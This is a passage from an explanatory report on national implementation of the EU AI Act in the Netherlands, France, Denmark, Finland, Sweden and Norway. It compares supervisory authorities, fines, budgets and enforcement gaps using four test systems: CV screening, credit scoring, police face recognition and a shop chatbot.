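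The authorities could impose fines up to the Act's ceilings and charge companies for the cost of supervision, at rates the minister sets. The draft sets higher maximum fines than German law for breaches of some secondary duties. An organisation that skips a required fundamental rights impact assessment, or fails to explain an AI-assisted decision to the person affected, could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the Act's second-highest ceiling, compared with €50,000 in Germany. The draft's article on fines also contains no exception for public bodies, which German authorities cannot fine.

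### Objections to the Dutch plan

Five parties put written questions to the government in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The right-liberal VVD complained that the government had described its choice to spread supervision over ten authorities without justifying it. This is only partly fair, because the government did explain in its letter that organisations can keep the supervisors they know. But it said little about the resulting loss of efficiency.

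The Christian Democrats (CDA) asked how companies and citizens would know which authority to approach, and the right-wing JA21 asked who would take the lead when responsibilities overlap. The draft relies on agreement between the authorities, which must publish a cooperation protocol committing them to interpret the Act as uniformly as possible. The AP and the minister are to coordinate the authorities and help them build expertise, but neither can overrule another authority, and the draft's chapter on cooperation names nobody to settle disputes. The German coordination centre has the same weakness.

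The AFM, a future supervisor, considered the draft implementing act workable in principle but wanted changes to the division of tasks and better arrangements for capacity and data sharing, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026).

Four of the five parties worried about money or staff. The government had written that the new tasks might require extra funds or a "reprioritisation" of existing ones. The left-wing PRO called it unrealistic to expect supervision without higher costs, and feared the AP would have to choose between its old and new tasks. The November motion suggests this worry was justified.

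The delay also drew criticism. The VVD asked whether the European Commission might take action against the Netherlands. PRO said that practices banned since February 2025 were still going on and asked who could intervene. Since August 2026, the AI Office can intervene when the systems belong to very large online platforms. For most other systems, no Dutch authority can yet enforce the ban itself.

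The VVD also doubted that the planned sandbox would be ready by August 2026, but the Omnibus has since moved that deadline to August 2027. All the supervisors would run one sandbox together. It would offer legal and technical advice, but no computing power or data, and it could not exempt anyone from the rules.

### The AP's present work and its budget

The AP has coordinated Dutch regulators' supervision of algorithms since 2023, through a department called the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes. It publishes regular reports on the risks of AI and algorithms. This role does not include enforcing the AI Act, so when the AP takes action over an algorithm, it does so as the privacy regulator.

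In November 2026, for example, the AP found that the Dutch tax administration failed to meet privacy requirements in 10 of 12 areas, as Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reported. The tax administration could not prove that people played a meaningful part in decisions involving algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. The tax administration said it would need several more years to put data protection in order everywhere.

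The AP would take on the AI Act while its budget is shrinking. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the AP will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and €49.4 million in 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million.

Its new chair, Potjewijd, is also controversial because he used to work for the law firm De Brauw and defended companies such as TikTok, Uber and Meta. Digital rights groups think this damages the AP's credibility, while others value his expertise. Until May 2027 he may not take part in discussions about several technology companies that he or the firm represented, according to Drimble's *Voorzitter Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens moet afzijdig blijven over ex-klanten* (2026). The dispute matters somewhat less for the AI Act because the draft would put another board member in charge of it.

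### The four test systems and where to complain today

The Dutch answers in the table follow from the draft law and the government's letter. The French answers are less certain and rest partly on the Act's defaults, which point to the financial supervisor (ACPR) for credit scoring and to an independent body such as the CNIL for the police.

| System | France (proposed) | Netherlands (proposed) | What existing law already allows |
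|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's CV-screening tool | Probably the CNIL | AP | CNIL or AP can act under the GDPR |
| Bank's credit scoring | Probably the ACPR | AFM or DNB | CNIL or AP can act under the GDPR |
| Police face recognition | Probably the CNIL | AP, for both recordings and live use | CNIL or AP can act under data protection law for the police |
| Shop's chatbot | Probably the DGCCRF, perhaps with Arcom | AP | Consumer authorities can act if it misleads customers |

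The enforcement gap is widest for the chatbot, because failing to tell users they are talking to an AI does not necessarily break any law other than the AI Act. In the Netherlands, the consumer authority ACM can already intervene when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers, and the DGCCRF has a similar role in France. In both countries, the AI Office can enforce the disclosure duty if it supervises the chatbot's provider.

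A rejected job applicant or borrower can ask the company whether a person reviewed the decision, and complain to the CNIL or the AP if a computer made it alone. The GDPR allows some fully automated decisions, for example where the person has given explicit consent. An applicant who suspects discrimination can also turn to the Défenseur des droits in France or the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute.

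Complaints to the AP may take a long time to resolve. The AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, and the number of complaints was 75% higher than the year before, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AP ontvangt fors meer privacyklachten*. Monterie wrote that the AP already struggles to handle complaints on time, and the Uber drivers waited six years for a decision. A breach of the AI Act alone does not yet give the AP a basis to act, and the CNIL has none either while France has no implementing law. A complaint to either data protection authority should therefore explain how the system used the person's data or what it decided about them.

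## Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Norway: four stages of implementation

Denmark met the EU deadline of 2 August 2025, but with a law that covers only prohibited practices. Finland's broader law took effect five months later. The Swedish government named authorities in June 2026, in a decision that expires on 31 December. The AI Act does not yet apply in Norway, which is outside the EU.

| Country | Legal basis | In effect since | Market surveillance authorities | Single point of contact |
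|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Act no. 467 of 14 May 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Three, for prohibited practices only | Agency for Digital Government |
| Finland | Act 1377/2025 | 1 January 2026 | Eight | Traficom |
| Sweden | Government decision | 4 June 2026 | Four, until 31 December 2026 | PTS |
| Norway | None yet | – | None yet | Nkom (planned) |

### Denmark: an early law on prohibited practices

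The digital minister at the time, Olsen (2025), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, presented the Danish bill to parliament as a framework for supervising prohibited AI systems. It became Act no. 467. Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), to give the law its Danish title, divides the work between three existing bodies:

- The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, building face databases from scraped images, and reading emotions at work or in education. It is also the notifying authority.
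- The data protection authority (Datatilsynet) supervises the bans on predicting crimes from profiling alone and on using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions.
- The Court Administration (Domstolsstyrelsen) supervises the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work. Within judicial work, the court concerned decides for itself, and its decision can go to a higher court within four weeks.

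The Danish authorities can demand any information they need, including information to establish whether a case falls under their authority. They may enter business premises at any time without a court order, examine an AI system on the spot and bring outside experts, with police help if necessary. German authorities must normally keep to working hours. During the bill's preparation, Digitaliseringsministeriet, the Danish digital ministry, stressed that the authorities may demand information and enter premises only when this is proportionate and necessary. The authorities can also order a company to comply, publish their decisions and, while they investigate a system that may pose a risk, suspend its supply.

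A breach is a criminal offence in Denmark, so a contested case goes to court. Unlike German authorities, the Danish authorities cannot issue a fine on their own. The digital minister may allow them to offer a fixed penalty instead of going to court, but only if the offender admits the breach and agrees to pay. Obstructing an inspection or ignoring an order is also an offence. The limitation period is five years.

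The law covers seven of the eight original bans and leaves out the one on live face recognition by the police. The likely reason is Denmark's opt-out from EU justice and home affairs policy. The AI Act's preamble, which the Danish law reprints in an annex, exempts Denmark from this ban. It also exempts police use in Denmark from at least part of the two bans that the data protection authority supervises. The Danish law doesn't mention the new bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child abuse material, so it apparently gives no Danish authority the power to enforce them under the AI Act.

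In September 2026 the Agency for Digital Government announced that it had finished its first inspections, which covered telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Denmark has therefore moved beyond guidance in supervising the bans, while the Netherlands and France still lack an authority with the power to inspect under the Act.

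The previous Danish government introduced a second bill to cover supervision of the rest of the AI Act, but it lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. When the transparency obligations took effect in August, no Danish authority was responsible for them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report from the news agency Ritzau. The ministry expected the bill to return as soon as possible in the parliamentary year starting in October.

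Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told Ritzau that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The AI Office can do little about this because the duty to label a deepfake falls on whoever publishes it, and the Office supervises only providers and their corporate groups. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business association Dansk Industri argued that companies should at least have an authority that can advise them, since they cannot postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year.

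Act no. 467 therefore provides no supervisor for the ordinary versions of the four test systems. The Agency for Digital Government could act against the employer's CV-screening tool only if the tool did something prohibited, such as reading emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews. A customer can turn to the AI Office about the shop's chatbot if the Office supervises the provider. Otherwise, the customer can rely only on other laws, such as consumer and data protection law.

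### Finland: eight regulators and a main supervisor for transparency

Finland's Act 1377/2025, on the supervision of certain AI systems, also relies on existing regulators but gives them a much wider task. Hannes Snellman's *AI Act*, an overview by a Finnish law firm, lists eight market surveillance authorities:

- Traficom, the transport and communications agency
- Tukes, which oversees product safety and chemicals
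- Fimea, the medicines agency
- the Energy Authority
- the Financial Supervisory Authority
- the Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman
- Customs
- the Finnish Supervisory Authority, a general licensing and inspection agency

Parliament changed four other laws at the same time, including those on the financial supervisor, the Energy Authority and the enforcement of fines. The notifying authorities are Traficom, Fimea, the economy ministry and the health ministry, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

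This is the same decentralised model that the Dutch government wants, and it has the same drawback that a company may not know which regulator to ask. Finland has made the answer fairly simple for transparency, at least, because Traficom is the main supervisor and the sector regulators handle only the transparency obligations of high-risk systems. For example, if an employer's CV-screening tool interviews applicants through a chatbot, the regulator that supervises the tool, rather than Traficom, deals with a missing transparency notice.

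Traficom published guidance on 20 August 2026, less than three weeks after the obligations took effect. It advises organisations to treat transparency as part of their normal AI management and to start by identifying every service and process that uses AI. Traficom's *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026) lets the company choose the form of a label, as long as the label meets the Act's requirements, and recommends the European Commission's guidelines, code of practice and icons. The company remains responsible even if it follows them. Content too unrealistic to be mistaken for genuine needs no label, and nobody has to notify Traficom that they have left one out.

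Traficom also advises anyone who sees a suspicious image or video to check for a label, consider whether the content could give a false impression of a real event, person or statement, and if necessary ask whoever produced it how they made it. Anyone who still suspects a breach can report it to Traficom, while Danish citizens had no comparable office that month.

Traficom has so far presented itself mainly as a source of advice, much like the Bundesnetzagentur in Germany. The announcement doesn't mention fines, and Jarmo Riikonen, a head of unit at the agency, emphasised that the vast majority of content made with AI is acceptable and useful. Traficom describes its checks only in general terms, as assessing whether companies have disclosed their use of AI and labelled content properly.

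Finland's Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman is a market surveillance authority for some AI systems. It is also a fundamental-rights body, as are the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman and the Ombudsman for Equality.

### The four test systems in Finland

The list of eight authorities alone does not show how Finland divides the fields in Annex III. Table entries marked "probably" follow from the AI Act's defaults.

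| System | Authority under the AI Act | What it can enforce now |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's CV-screening tool | No EU default; Traficom is the place to ask | No high-risk duties before 2 December 2027 |
| Bank's credit scoring | Probably the Financial Supervisory Authority | No high-risk duties before 2 December 2027 |
| Police face recognition | Probably the Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman | The ban on live identification applies; high-risk duties for searches of recordings do not |
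| Shop's chatbot | Traficom, unless the AI Office supervises the provider | The duty to disclose |

The CV-screening tool is the hardest to assign to a regulator, because more than one of the eight could plausibly supervise it. Until December 2027, this uncertainty matters little to a rejected applicant, who can already complain to the Data Protection Ombudsman or an equality body under other laws.

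It is easier to identify who enforces the Act for the bank's credit scoring, because the AI Act gives that role to the financial supervisor by default, and Finland amended the law on its financial supervisor as part of the package.

Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman is the only data protection authority among the eight authorities, so it is by far the most likely to supervise police searches of recordings. The Finnish law alone determines who supervises the ban on live identification.

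The chatbot is the only system for which a Finnish authority can already enforce the duty at issue. If the shop bought the chatbot from a software firm that built it on another company's model, the customer can report the missing notice to Traficom, which would take it up with the software firm as the provider. A customer in Denmark would have no national authority under the Act to report it to.

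Finland still has to pass a second law, mainly to set up its regulatory sandbox. The Finnish government's 2025 draft, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av lagen*, would have Traficom establish and run the sandbox. The consultation ended on 2 June 2025, but as of mid-October 2026 Hannes Snellman still listed the final government proposal as forthcoming. The delay is less serious now that countries have until August 2027 to open a sandbox.

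### Sweden: authorities with an expiry date

Sweden had a detailed plan before it had designated any authorities. A government inquiry, Utredningen om AI-förordningen (2025), published its report, SOU 2025:101, on 6 October 2025. It proposed the post and telecoms authority, PTS, as coordinator, single point of contact and main supervisor of the transparency obligations. The data protection authority, IMY, would have the main responsibility for the bans, and product regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, such as cableways and gas appliances. According to the law firm Setterwalls (2025), the inquiry wanted a supplementary Swedish law to apply from 2 August 2026.

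The government instead began with an instruction to five agencies on 4 June 2026. Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026) sets out their areas precisely:

- PTS, headed by Dan Sjöblom, supervises high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits and emergency calls, as well as in radio equipment. It also enforces most transparency obligations, is the single point of contact and must set up the regulatory sandbox.
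- Finansinspektionen, the financial supervisor, covers credit scoring within its remit and the pricing of life and health insurance.
- IMY covers biometrics, policing, migration, justice and elections, along with any credit scoring outside Finansinspektionen's remit. It also enforces the duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.
- Läkemedelsverket, the medical products agency, supervises AI in medical devices and is the notifying authority for them.
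- Swedac, the accreditation agency, is the notifying authority for everything else.

PTS and Finansinspektionen enforce the Act's bans in the Annex III areas they supervise, and IMY enforces them everywhere else. If an employer illegally uses AI to read its staff's emotions, PTS is responsible because employment is one of its areas. IMY would handle a case involving a game that manipulates its players.

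It is clearer in Sweden than in Finland which authority supervises each test system. PTS is responsible for the CV-screening tool and the chatbot, and Finansinspektionen for the bank's credit scoring. IMY supervises police face recognition, both live and in recordings, so Sweden avoids Germany's uncertainty over live identification. The decision leaves out most of the product regulators that the inquiry had proposed, but this matters little until the rules for their products start in August 2028.

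The decision names authorities but does not provide for inspection powers, procedures or fines, which the inquiry had intended to put into law. PTS can contact companies, give advice and receive complaints, but it apparently still needs a Swedish statute before it can impose a fine under the AI Act. Sweden is therefore ahead of the Netherlands in naming authorities, but not clearly ahead in giving them the power to impose penalties.

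PTS checks systems whose provider built them on another company's model, as well as organisations in Sweden that publish deepfakes. The AI Office alone supervises whether services such as ChatGPT and Gemini comply with the marking rule, because OpenAI and Google develop both the services and the models they use. News coverage has sometimes overstated PTS's role. For example, Hannasdotter (2026), in *2 december*, described PTS as the Swedish authority that checks whether such services mark their output.

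#### What happens to PTS on 1 January 2027

The government's instruction to all five agencies ends on 31 December 2026. The next day, PTS will merge with Digg, the agency for digital government, into a new authority called Digitaliseringsmyndigheten. The government argued in an earlier decision, *Uppdrag till Post- och telestyrelsen att förbereda ett inordnande*, that a single agency could combine the two bodies' expertise and speed up digitalisation in the public sector.

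Regeringen's *Förordning med instruktion för Digitaliseringsmyndigheten* (2026), an ordinance of 3 September, sets out the new agency's duties. They include supervising telecoms, post, digital platforms and cybersecurity, and guiding public bodies on using AI, but not market surveillance under the AI Act. The government may still assign that task through a separate decision, as it did for PTS. But the ordinance alone does not transfer PTS's role to its successor, and all five agencies, including IMY and Finansinspektionen, which are not part of the merger, would need a new or extended decision.

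Companies will still have to comply with the transparency obligations and the bans in January, whatever the government decides, but the office that answers their questions in December may no longer have that task.

In April 2026 the government proposed increasing IMY's budget by SEK 1 million (about €108,000) for its AI Act duties, according to MLex's *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties* (2026). That is roughly the annual cost of one employee, and IMY must supervise AI in policing, migration, courts and elections. Its priorities for 2026 include AI in the public sector and tools for law enforcement, according to MLex's *Swedish privacy watchdog to focus on AI, child protection, law enforcement*.

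### Norway: why the AI Act does not apply yet

Norway takes part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), together with Iceland and Liechtenstein. A new EU regulation does not apply there automatically. It has to go through two stages:

1. The EU and the three countries agree, in the EEA Joint Committee, to add the regulation to the EEA Agreement. They can adapt it, for example by settling who exercises the European Commission's powers in the three countries.
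2. Norway makes the regulation part of its own law. For the AI Act, the government plans a separate statute, the KI-loven (AI law), which must pass through parliament.

According to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU and EEA law, the AI Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement and the date for the Norwegian law is not settled. Norway meanwhile attends the AI Board as an observer.

In March 2025 Karianne Tung, then Norway's digital minister, announced that a draft law would go out for consultation before the summer and should take effect from late summer 2026. She promised that Norway would be "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported that Norway still had no law in place by 2 August 2026.

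Part of the further delay comes from the EU. The Omnibus changed the AI Act, so Norway has to include the changes in its own preparations, and the government opened a consultation on them on 30 October 2026. Teige (2026) points out in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the consultation changes no existing Norwegian rules. Torgeir Micaelsen, Tung's successor, expects the amendments to simplify requirements for businesses and give them more opportunities to test new products.

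The planned structure is clearer than the timetable. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) gives three bodies a role:

- Nkom, the communications authority, would coordinate supervision, work with the regulators of individual sectors and serve as the single point of contact.
- Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, would assess the technical competence of organisations that want to certify AI systems. As of June 2026 Norway had not chosen a notifying authority, which would formally approve them.
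- KI-Norge (AI Norway), a unit within the digitalisation agency Digdir, would advise companies and public bodies and offer a sandbox, aimed especially at start-ups and smaller firms.

Not all businesses have welcomed the plan. Computer Weekly described fears that the law would drive more AI firms out of a country that start-ups were already leaving, partly because of high taxes on entrepreneurs. It also mentioned Norway's habit of adding stricter rules when it adopts EU law. Norwegian companies that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the AI Act there whether or not Norway adopts it. A company that sells a CV-screening tool in Sweden, for example, would face the Swedish authority rather than Nkom.

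No authority can yet enforce the AI Act in Norway against any of the four test systems. Norway differs most from the EU on the bans. The EU banned AI that infers employees' emotions in February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but in October 2026 *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) still described the ban as coming to Norway soon. The GDPR applies through the EEA Agreement, so the Norwegian data protection authority can already act if an employer or a bank misuses personal data in an AI system.

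Iceland is in the same position, and as of June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no clear choice of authorities there.
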